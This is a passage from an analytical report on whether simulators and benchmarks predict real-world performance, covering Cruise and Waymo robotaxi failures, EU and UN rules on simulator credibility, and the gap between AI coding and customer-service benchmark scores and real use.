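A month after the crash, the news site The Intercept published extracts from internal Cruise documents about children. Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* quotes an assessment that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". It also quotes Cruise's complaint of "low exposure" to small pedestrians, which left the company with too few encounters to estimate the risk.

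Cruise had some warning from its tests. In one test drive, a car detected a child-sized dummy and still hit it with a mirror at 28 miles per hour. Simulated tests near a small child also raised doubts inside the company, according to Newsio. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reports that Cruise acknowledged that, in simulation, its cars had trouble tracking children at the roadside, but said it had since fixed the problem.

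These reports show that simulation had found a weakness while the cars were in service. They do not show that Cruise ignored it, since the company says it made a fix. This weakness did not cause the October crash, in which the pedestrian was an adult. The evidence comes from leaked extracts that journalists chose, so the full documents might look better or worse.

Cruise replied that its cars might collide with a child once in 300 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 900 million miles without such a collision, and Cruise had driven about five million. Even if the true rate had been 60 times as high, or one in five million miles, the fleet would have had a 37% chance of driving five million miles without hitting a child. The estimate must have depended heavily on simulation or other modelling, in an area where Cruise's own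 staff thought they had too little data.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly failed to do so in Atlanta and Austin, Texas. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* describes a fault in which the cars stopped or slowed correctly but moved off while the lights were still flashing. The recall covers software released on or after August 20, 2025 and before November 5. The start date suggests that the August 20 release introduced the fault.

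The violations continued after the first software update. Austin's school district had recorded 19 when it wrote to the federal regulator. Five of them came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) dates the update to November 17 and reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo may have released the software by November 5 and finished installing it on November 17, in which case some of the five violations may have involved cars with the old version.

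That cannot explain the later violations. *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (Community Impact, 2025) reports that the district recorded its 20th violation on December 1. The district again asked Waymo to stop driving while children travelled to and from school, but Waymo refused because it disagreed about the risk. On December 10, Waymo told the regulator about a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB lists further incidents on January 12 and 14, 2026, and it opened an investigation on January 23 (Education Week, 2026).

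By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. Fourteen came in roughly the first 11 weeks of the school year, before November 5, and ten came in the next 10 weeks, which included the winter holidays. These counts don't show a large improvement, but they are small, and the number of Waymo cars near Austin's buses may have grown.

None of these accounts explains how Waymo tested the November software, or whether its tests before August included a simulated school bus. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) includes a photograph of Waymo testing its software with Austin's school buses in December 2025, after the company had declared the problem fixed.

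Waymo would have needed many encounters with stopped school buses to support its claim to be better than human drivers. If human drivers illegally pass one stopped school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that it was doing at least as well. It could simulate that many quickly, but the result would depend on whether the simulated lights, stop arms and children behaved like those in Austin. The next violation came only two weeks after the November 17 update.

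Illegally passing a bus rarely causes a collision, so the cars' generally low crash rates do not reflect this problem. A driving score that deducts points only for crashes and running red lights would not reflect it either. Waymo's release criteria include obeying traffic law, so the gap was probably in the tests or targets for that criterion.

### One fault in every car

A single software update can put the same fault in thousands of vehicles, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses is a danger in only one. Cummings cites Cruise's collision with an articulated bus in March 2023 as an example of a coding error. Cruise (2023) told the regulator that a software release on January 12 had introduced the wrong prediction behind the collision. Cruise corrected the error in all affected vehicles on March 25, and no other collision had resulted from it.

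Even ordinary simulators are supposed to be good at testing each new release against a library of old situations. This works only if the library contains the situation in which the new version goes wrong. For Cruise, that situation was an articulated bus with its front section hidden from the car's sensors.

Other problems arise only when many cars have trouble at once, so a simulator that tests one car at a time cannot show them. Suppose a power cut knocks out the traffic signals in part of a city, and 500 driverless cars ask for remote help before crossing a junction. In a simulation of a single car, an assistant answers immediately and the car moves off after 30 seconds. In the power cut, 20 assistants taking 30 seconds per request can handle 40 cars a minute, so the last car waits more than 12 minutes and may block an ambulance, even though every car has behaved as designed and none has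 crashed.

Stalled cars were a problem for Cruise. Koopman mentions repeated conflicts between the company and San Francisco over cars that obstructed emergency crews and traffic. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise cars for stalling and braking inappropriately hard, both of which can increase the risk of a crash. The agency gathered information from Cruise and five other operators, and closed the case after Cruise issued a recall.

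Hard braking can also injure someone without a crash. A safety driver who has leaned forward to look at a screen may be hurt when the car brakes sharply for a plastic bag. The run would still get a perfect collision score, and the software may even be rewarded for caution. Uber's delay had the opposite effect. It protected the people in the car from false alarms but put anyone in front of it at greater risk. A developer that counts only collisions, or only uncomfortable braking, will not see that reducing one kind of harm increases the other.

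### Sorting the causes

The available evidence supports some explanations better than others.

| Failure | Most likely reason it got past simulation | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Missing scenario | Uber may have simulated jaywalkers with perfect labels |
| Cruise, articulated bus | Missing scenario | Cruise did not publish the tests for the January release |
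| Cruise, pedestrian thrown into its lane | Missing scenario | The commissioned reports did not examine earlier tests |
| Cruise, dragging after the impact | Missing scenario or harm not scored | The same |
| Cruise, weakness around children | Known result, perhaps not acted on soon enough | Cruise says it fixed the tracking problem |
| Waymo, school buses before November 2025 | Missing scenario or harm not scored | Waymo did not say what it had simulated |
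| Waymo, school buses after the first update | Known failure with an inadequate repair | Waymo's tests of the update may have given a wrong result |
| Cruise, stalled cars and hard braking | Harm not scored | Cruise may have measured these separately |

Missing scenarios appear most often, which is consistent with Koopman's argument. But most of the situations involved everyday traffic, such as jaywalkers, long buses and school buses, which a test designer could easily have listed. Only the pedestrian thrown from one lane to another was nearly unforeseeable. Better test planning might therefore have prevented more of these failures than Koopman's account of rare events implies, though it would not help with unforeseen hazards.

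The table contains no confirmed case of a developer's vehicle crashing in a situation that its simulator had wrongly shown to be safe. Urtasun's realism score is meant to prevent this kind of error. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that these errors are rare, because developers seldom publish the simulations they ran before a failure. Waymo's November update could be an example if the company's confidence in it came from simulation.

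### Faults that never reached the road

These failures are a biased sample, because when simulation exposes a dangerous fault and engineers repair it, there is no crash for investigators to report. Suppose two developers' software each has 1,000 dangerous faults, and one developer's simulator catches 990 while the other's catches 500. Every fault that reaches the road is one the simulator missed, so a list of crashes makes both simulators look useless. The list can show which kinds of fault get through, but not what share the simulator caught.

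Crash rates partly correct for this. Waymo's low crash rate suggests that its tests as a whole prevent many failures, but it doesn't show how much of that is due to simulation.

The bias explains why Uber's and Cruise's crashes involved situations their tests had missed, but it does not explain why Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the school district had shown the company recordings. It also does not help a developer use a clean simulator record as proof of safety, because that argument depends on how many faults remain.

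A developer could estimate that number by comparing two methods of testing. Suppose simulation finds 80 faults in a release, and track and road tests find 50, including 40 that simulation also found. Simulation then found 80% of the faults that the other tests found. If it also found 80% of all faults, there are about 100 in total. The two methods together found 90, so about ten remain undetected.

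The estimate assumes that a fault which escapes one method is no more likely to escape the other. Uber's case shows how this assumption can fail. Its cars had met jaywalkers on the road for months, yet its engineers had still not designed the software to account for them. If the same people plan both kinds of test, they may overlook the same faults in both, leaving more than the estimated ten.

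## What regulators accepted and how those decisions turned out

Regulators have to decide what evidence is good enough before anyone has been hurt. In Europe, manufacturers need approval before they can sell a vehicle, and the law lists what they must show before simulated results count. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator steps in mostly after something goes wrong.

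### How the UN method checks a simulator

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. In June 2021 the forum adopted UNECE's *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)*. The method combines simulation, track tests and road tests with audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of cars in service.

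Simulated results count only after a credibility assessment, which checks that the simulator is accurate enough for the decision it supports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* made this assessment binding for driverless vehicles in the European Union in 2022. The table lists the assessment's main parts, with an invented example of a car that has to stop for a pedestrian.

| Part of the assessment | What the manufacturer must provide | Example |
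|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The scenarios and limits within which the results count | Dry roads in daylight, up to 50 kilometres per hour |
| Modelling assumptions | What the model simplifies, and why the remaining error is acceptable | Every street has the same tyre grip |
| Validation | A comparison with physical tests, using stated measures and thresholds | When the real and simulated cars detect a dummy, brake and stop |
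| Uncertainty | The likely error in the final result, with a safety margin to match | The real car may need 2.1 metres more to stop |
| Record-keeping | A "simulation handbook", with every result traceable to a stored version of the simulator | An inspector can ask for a rerun on the version that produced the result |

The 2.1 metres could come from paired tests. Suppose the real car needs on average 0.5 metres more to stop than the simulated one, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of real stops will be at most 0.5 + 1.64 × 1 ≈ 2.1 metres longer. A simulated car that stops 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian should therefore not count as a pass.

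The regulation sets no minimum accuracy for simulators. Manufacturers choose the measures and thresholds, then justify them to the authority. This is sensible because a simulator for parking needs different accuracy from one for motorway driving, but it leaves a lot to the authority's judgement. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU rules as general and qualitative. It also objects that the rules and four similar frameworks suit a single model better than a simulator assembled from many.

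Small errors can add up in such a simulator. A sensor model that detects a pedestrian 0.1 seconds too early and a brake model that responds 0.1 seconds too early might each pass a separate test. Together, at 20 metres per second, they would make the simulated car stop 4 metres before the real one would. The EU rules require manufacturers to carry uncertainties through to the final result, but allow them to validate the sensor, vehicle and traffic models separately, without a paired test of the complete simulator.

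Older UN regulations also accept simulated tests if the manufacturer validates them against physical ones. According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), these regulations include 152 on emergency braking, 157 on automated lane keeping and 171 on driver assistance.

### Approval in the European Union

Regulation 2022/1426 covers driverless vehicles that serve a set area or route, and cars that park themselves. Approval tests can be run in simulation, on a track and on public roads, but the approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority has to run or watch a minimum set of physical tests, to the extent that they apply to the vehicle's operating domain.

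These include a pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres per hour, a cyclist crossing at 15, a vehicle cutting in, and a stationary obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lanes. In another test, the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. This test guards against the phantom braking that Cummings described.

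The authority chooses the exact speeds, positions and road curvature and can add scenarios, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for one fixed version of each test. The minimum list has no test of what the car does after it hits someone. In San Francisco, Cruise's car hit a pedestrian and then dragged them.

Physical tests on this scale can expose a badly wrong simulator, but they reveal little about rare failures. If a car passes 20 similar runs in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Most of the evidence about unusual situations will therefore come from simulation and the manufacturer's own road tests.

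The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. After approval, manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay and send the authority a yearly report showing that the vehicle's safety in service is consistent with what the manufacturer and authority assessed before launch. Outsiders could not make this comparison of predicted and observed safety for Waymo's releases.

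The comparison will be weak at first because fleets will be small. Suppose 200 vehicles each drive 50,000 kilometres in a year, and the manufacturer predicted one injury crash per 2 million kilometres, or five that year. Even if the prediction is right, the fleet will have ten or more crashes by chance in about 3% of years. If the authority treats ten crashes as a sign of a problem, a fleet with twice the predicted crash rate would reach that number in only 54% of years. The regulation does not set such a threshold. The authority must share the report with other authorities and the Commission, but the reporting rules do not require anyone to publish it.

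The EU also has little driverless service. It first limited approval of complete driverless vehicles to small production runs. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the Commission plans to allow unlimited production and to set up test zones and corridors for automated driving. In Hamburg, Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia began offering free rides in self-driving vans in 2026, but with safety operators on board (Popa, 2026, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*). TÜV NORD's *Are things finally on the move* reports that Volkswagen expects German approval to remove the operators by 2027.

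### The UN rules of 2026

On June 24, 2026, the world forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as a shared method for validating such vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also be used in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

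Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on July 30. The regulation becomes binding on participating countries six months after that notification unless more than a fifth of them object, and individual countries can opt out.

Both sets of rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass marks. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group on automated driving, explained this in the session reports for UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft global rule by the law firm Sidley, adds that manufacturers must show their simulation tools are credible, and that regulators can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

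Regulation 185 also requires manufacturers to measure coverage, meaning how completely their tests represent the situations in the operating domain. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors check "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars", which are the virtual, track and road tests. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in the requirement. Its claim that miles driven are not evidence goes further than the paragraphs it quotes.

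Coverage depends on which situations the manufacturer thought to list. Suppose a manufacturer lists 10 speeds, 5 kinds of weather and 8 kinds of road user, which gives 400 combinations. Testing 380 of them would give 95% coverage. If the list includes pedestrians and cyclists but not people pushing bicycles, coverage would still be 95%, even though the tests omit the situation in which Uber's car killed a woman. Koopman's objection therefore applies to coverage too, although the rule at least requires manufacturers to show regulators their list.

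The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, as long as the tests stay within what the simulator can do. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, such a test can reveal a badly chosen scenario but not an error in the simulator.

The draft standard is a "competent and careful human driver", which is stricter than the EU's comparison with ordinary manual driving. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, asked how anyone would measure performance against that standard. Crash records cannot show how such a driver would perform, as with the driver in Waymo's NIEON model. A manufacturer would probably have to simulate the driver, so the result would depend on the driver model as well as the simulated world.

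Governments are still correcting the text of Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a British paper from September 2026 that found some requirements lack matching instructions for assessing them. Japan wants the next phase of work to consider end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to reproduce their behaviour. The FIA, the world motorsport and motoring federation, called the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

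Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard, a careful and competent human driver. It leaves the detailed tests to later regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Ministers must monitor how authorised vehicles perform against the government's safety principles and publish annual reports. The reports could be the first official public comparison between a safety standard and results on the road, but the Act does not require them to include manufacturers' simulated predictions.

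China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that China was preparing a national regulation based on the draft global rule, with additional and more detailed provisions. Its requirements for simulators matter a great deal because China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Neither country is a party to the agreement behind Regulation 185, so Regulation 185 will not bind them.

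### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. No federal official tests how well an automated driving system drives before it goes on the road. NHTSA instead collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls, as it did after Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

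The federal changes in 2026 mostly reduced regulation. On June 3, NHTSA published 14 final rules removing obsolete text from its standards, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). NHTSA also sought to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years, with lighter duties for companies. On July 31, it asked for comments on new voluntary guidance that would cover safety cases and advanced testing methods. The comment period lasts until July 2027.

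The global rule does not require American companies to prove their simulators are accurate either. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that countries in the relevant agreement should start a process to adopt such a rule, but can decline if they give written reasons.

Consumer Reports supported the safety case in the draft rule but warned that, in the American system, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It asked NHTSA to arrange independent assessment and to require mileage data along with crash reports. In its survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones.

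California does require a company to get one DMV permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy its cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company can carry paying passengers. A company can therefore build up a road record at each stage before it seeks approval for the next.

### Decisions and what followed

The table lists some of the clearest decisions about permits and exemptions, including one from Germany reported in August 2026 in *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany* (Huang, 2026).

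| Decision | Main evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona suspends Uber's tests, March 2018 | The fatal crash in Tempe | Uber ended its Arizona programme |
| Pennsylvania lets Uber resume tests with safety drivers, December 2018 | Uber's account of its changes after the crash | Uber sold the unit two years later without having run a driverless service |
| NHTSA exempts Nuro's small delivery vehicle from rules on mirrors, windscreens and rear cameras, February 2020 | The argument that a vehicle with nobody inside does not need them | Nuro never built a large fleet of them, so there is no useful crash rate |
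| California lets Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, August 2023 | A DMV permit and a passenger safety plan | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit 75 days later |
| California gives Waymo the same permission on the same day | A DMV permit and a passenger safety plan | Injury crash rate in the city 64% to 90% below human drivers, depending on the benchmark |
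| California suspends Cruise's driverless permit, October 2023 | The crash and Cruise's incomplete account of it | General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Germany lets Momenta, a Chinese company, test nationwide, August 2026 | Not public | Too early to judge |

California's decisions of August 10, 2023 are the most informative because two companies met the same formal requirements on the same day. Waymo went on to build a strong safety record, while Cruise lost its driverless permit within 11 weeks, so the requirements did not distinguish between them. The comparison is limited because Cruise's suspension was partly about honesty and nobody has published the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate.

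None of these decisions is known to have depended on a simulator score, though simulation played a part in some of the cases. Uber replayed its fatal crash in simulation with newer software before it resumed testing. Cruise used simulation to estimate how often its fault might recur, but only after California had suspended the company. Companies file much of their evidence confidentially, so simulated results may have influenced officials without appearing in the public record.

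Regulators ordered the suspensions after real crashes, and they granted the permissions mostly on the basis of earlier permits, documents and the companies' own accounts. These decisions therefore don't show whether regulators would do well to trust simulators, only that a company could obtain permission without publishing evidence that its simulator was accurate.

No regulator is known to have published a comparison of a company's predicted crash rate with its actual rate later on. Researchers and Waymo have compared Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers, but those comparisons do not test a prediction.

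European officials are looking for measures that would indicate safety sooner than crash counts can. GlobalAutoRegs describes a Commission presentation from October 2026 that used recordings of human drivers, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and one based on the time to a possible collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the measure would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen ordinary drive 88% of the time.

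A simulator can produce both measures, so a regulator could compare them with road data long before a fleet had enough crashes for a meaningful count. But recognising a crash in a recording is easier than forecasting how many crashes a fleet will have. Someone would still need to show that fleets with fewer close approaches later injure fewer people.

### Inspecting a private simulator

The practical case for accepting simulated evidence is strong. *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024), by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, makes the same points about cost, scale and danger as developers do. A regulator that refused simulated evidence would have to rely on a few physical tests or on road driving that had already put the public at risk.

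In its guidance, the University of York accepts that simulation can justify less road testing if the developer validates the simulation first. It also says that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary, because of the unknown hazards that Koopman worries about.

Regulators also face a more basic difficulty because the simulator belongs to the company they are judging. They may not have its code, its sensor data or staff who could find a mistake in either. Auditors can confirm that the company followed its own procedures and kept its records in order, but they are less likely to notice an error in the simulator itself, such as pedestrians that are slightly too easy to detect.

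Under the EU rules, authorities can audit the simulation handbook and run physical tests of the complete simulator. But they must accept the manufacturer's judgement of whether its simulation staff are competent, even though the rules treat expertise as part of the simulator's credibility. Participants at a UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones had not settled what qualifications test services and the authorities themselves should have, or how to handle uncertainty and safety margins, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

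Shared scenario sets would stop each company from choosing its own tests. If every company had to simulate the same 1,000 cut-ins, a regulator could at least see which companies had left out the difficult ones. But developers would tune their software to a published set, as entrants did with CARLA's driving score. A company with an unrealistically easy simulator would also still do well, because companies could simulate brakes, sensors and other drivers differently even in the same scenarios.

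A regulator could check the simulator without seeing its code by having the company submit its simulated results before a physical test. Suppose a company submits 10,000 simulated emergencies that its car handled safely, and the regulator picks 50 at random and repeats them on a track. If 5% of the safe results are wrong, the regulator has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 39%, so a convincing check would need closer to the 300 staged emergencies described earlier.

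## How well AI agents' benchmark scores have matched their performance in use

An agent benchmark gives an AI agent a task, a simulated workplace and a set of tools, and an automatic grader checks the result. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) closely examines τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which the workplace is the database of an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up orders, change bookings and process returns, while another language model plays the customer. If the agent cancels the wrong order, the database changes and the agent must continue from there. The benchmark is therefore a closed-loop simulation, with a simulated customer in place of other road users. At the end, the grader compares the database with the expected result and awards 1 point for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

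The three questions about driving simulators also apply to agent benchmarks: whether a benchmark reproduces how an agent behaves with real customers or real code, whether it ranks agents correctly, and whether it predicts how often they will do harm. Most of the evidence concerns the first question.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding benchmark for about a year and a half. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on a real problem report and the change that fixed it. The agent receives the report and the old code, and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The grader then runs tests that the agent can't see, and the patch gets credit only if it passes all of them. Some tests check that the patch fixes the problem, and the others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

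OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tests were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem report, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three faults although the report described only one.

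The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems and none of those 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. A higher score would require guessing what the tests checked for or already knowing it.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had already seen some of the answers in training, because the projects are public and their code and release notes end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the report did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem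 text for some problems. A high score could therefore reflect memory, as it did for the planner that scored well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Passing tests and getting code merged

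Code can also pass tests without being good enough to use. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, where maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agents often wrote code that worked but that a maintainer could not use as it stood because of its quality, its formatting or a lack of tests.

METR (2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and said whether they would merge them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68.

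Based on METR's averages, about 57.6% of the models' attempts passed the automatic tests, while maintainers would have merged 22.7%. Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, and dividing by that rate raises the models' merge rate to 33.4%, still 24.2 points below the test score. Because the sample had only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points.

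The real gap could be smaller than METR measured if some of the tests were faulty. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found only one where a good patch failed, but OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests among the hardest problems. METR's reviewers also could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models could not revise their patches after criticism, as a human contributor would. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. All five models are now more than a year old, so the gap may be different today.

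Some rejected patches were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. Users who don't check an agent's work can tidy a patch later, but they may not notice that a patch that passed its tests broke something else. Similarly, a driving system can score well in a simulator and still be unsafe on the road.

### What FrontierCode grades instead

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark is designed to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grader combines hidden tests with a list of the maintainer's criteria, such as whether the patch follows the project's conventions. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores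 zero, and any other patch receives a weighted total.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) put more weight on thoroughness. Suppose a bug report describes a crash when a program saves a file, and the same mistake also affects the code that exports files. An agent that repairs only the save function would fix the reported crash and pass ordinary tests, but it could lose marks on FrontierCode 2.0 because a careful developer would have looked for the same bug elsewhere. The new version also has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

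Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's October comparison, 45.5%. This is not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge, because the score gives partial credit to patches that meet all the blocking criteria. For the first FrontierCode, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reported a separate pass rate, which is closer to a merge rate. It also reported that the benchmark accepted 81% fewer bad solutions than SWE-bench Pro.

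FrontierCode is probably a better guide to useful code than SWE-bench Verified, but it still applies criteria that someone wrote in advance. Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged, partly because reviewers found subtle errors in the original. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure coding agents. A direct check would be to submit the agents' patches to active projects and compare the scores with what maintainers did.

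### Developers' time

A patch can be good enough to merge without saving developers time. In a controlled trial METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. METR says the result surprised its researchers and other experts partly because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. Using an agent takes 25 minutes of instructions and checking, and if the patch is unusable, the developer must still do the task by hand. If half the patches are usable, the average time is 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 minutes, which saves 5 minutes. If half the patches pass the tests but only a quarter are usable, the average is 25 + 0.75 × 60 = 70 minutes, which is 10 minutes slower than working by hand. Newer agents would do better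 if they produce more usable patches or need less checking, so the early-2025 result is weak evidence about today's tools.

### Research tasks handed to agents

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks its own staff had given to agents, and estimated how many the agents completed without human help. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. The table gives the estimates as EconoTimes reported them in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

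| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. They would succeed at 68% of a team's tasks if four-fifths were monitoring and the rest were code of this kind, but only 36% if the proportions were reversed. A benchmark score depends on its mix of tasks, just as a crash rate depends on the mix of roads, so it can mislead users whose mix is different.

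METR's time horizon allows a rough comparison with benchmarks. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with answers that a program can check. OpenAI's figures suggest a much shorter horizon for its internal work. If the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time task length doubles, the March figures give a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the October figures give about 2.2 hours, roughly a twelfth of METR's. These estimates imply that the horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's benchmark horizon.

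These estimates are crude, because they rely on a line through two points and assume that all tasks in a group are the same length. The models were also not all the same. But these problems cannot easily explain a twelvefold gap, which fits the idea that benchmarks favour tidy tasks.

The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is even larger. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But Naam's benchmark figures are conversions from a general index of model ability, not direct METR measurements, and the conversion adds another source of error.

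Using 80% as the standard also makes the comparison sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, which is one of the objections Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks researchers assign are impossible as described, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, so an agent could do equally well on possible tasks in both settings and still appear much worse at work. On the line through OpenAI's October figures, the 80% length is only about 16 minutes, so the horizon shrinks quickly as the standard rises.

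OpenAI's success rates share a weakness with disengagement rates, because people choose which tasks the agents receive. As researchers come to trust the agents, they may give them harder work, which would lower the success rate even if the agents had not changed. Researchers may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would raise it.

METR (2026) wrote in July that most benchmarks of AI research either do not compare agents with people or compare them over only one length of time, and that their tasks often do not resemble work at the leading AI companies.

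### Simulated customers and real ones

The closest equivalent to a paired driving test comes from customer service. Zhou and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people across 165 tasks. They also ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time, because they were easier customers. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated one would give a full name, an email address and an order number at once. People also complained when the agent made a mistake, whereas the models tended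 to politely try another approach.

Better models were not reliably more realistic customers, and they were not easy to correct with instructions. When the team told one model to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The automatic grader was a bigger problem than the customers. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. These figures imply that people would call about 68% of all conversations successful, which is close to the grader's 63.6% only because its errors in the two directions largely cancel. The grader's results differ from people's judgments in nearly half of the conversations.

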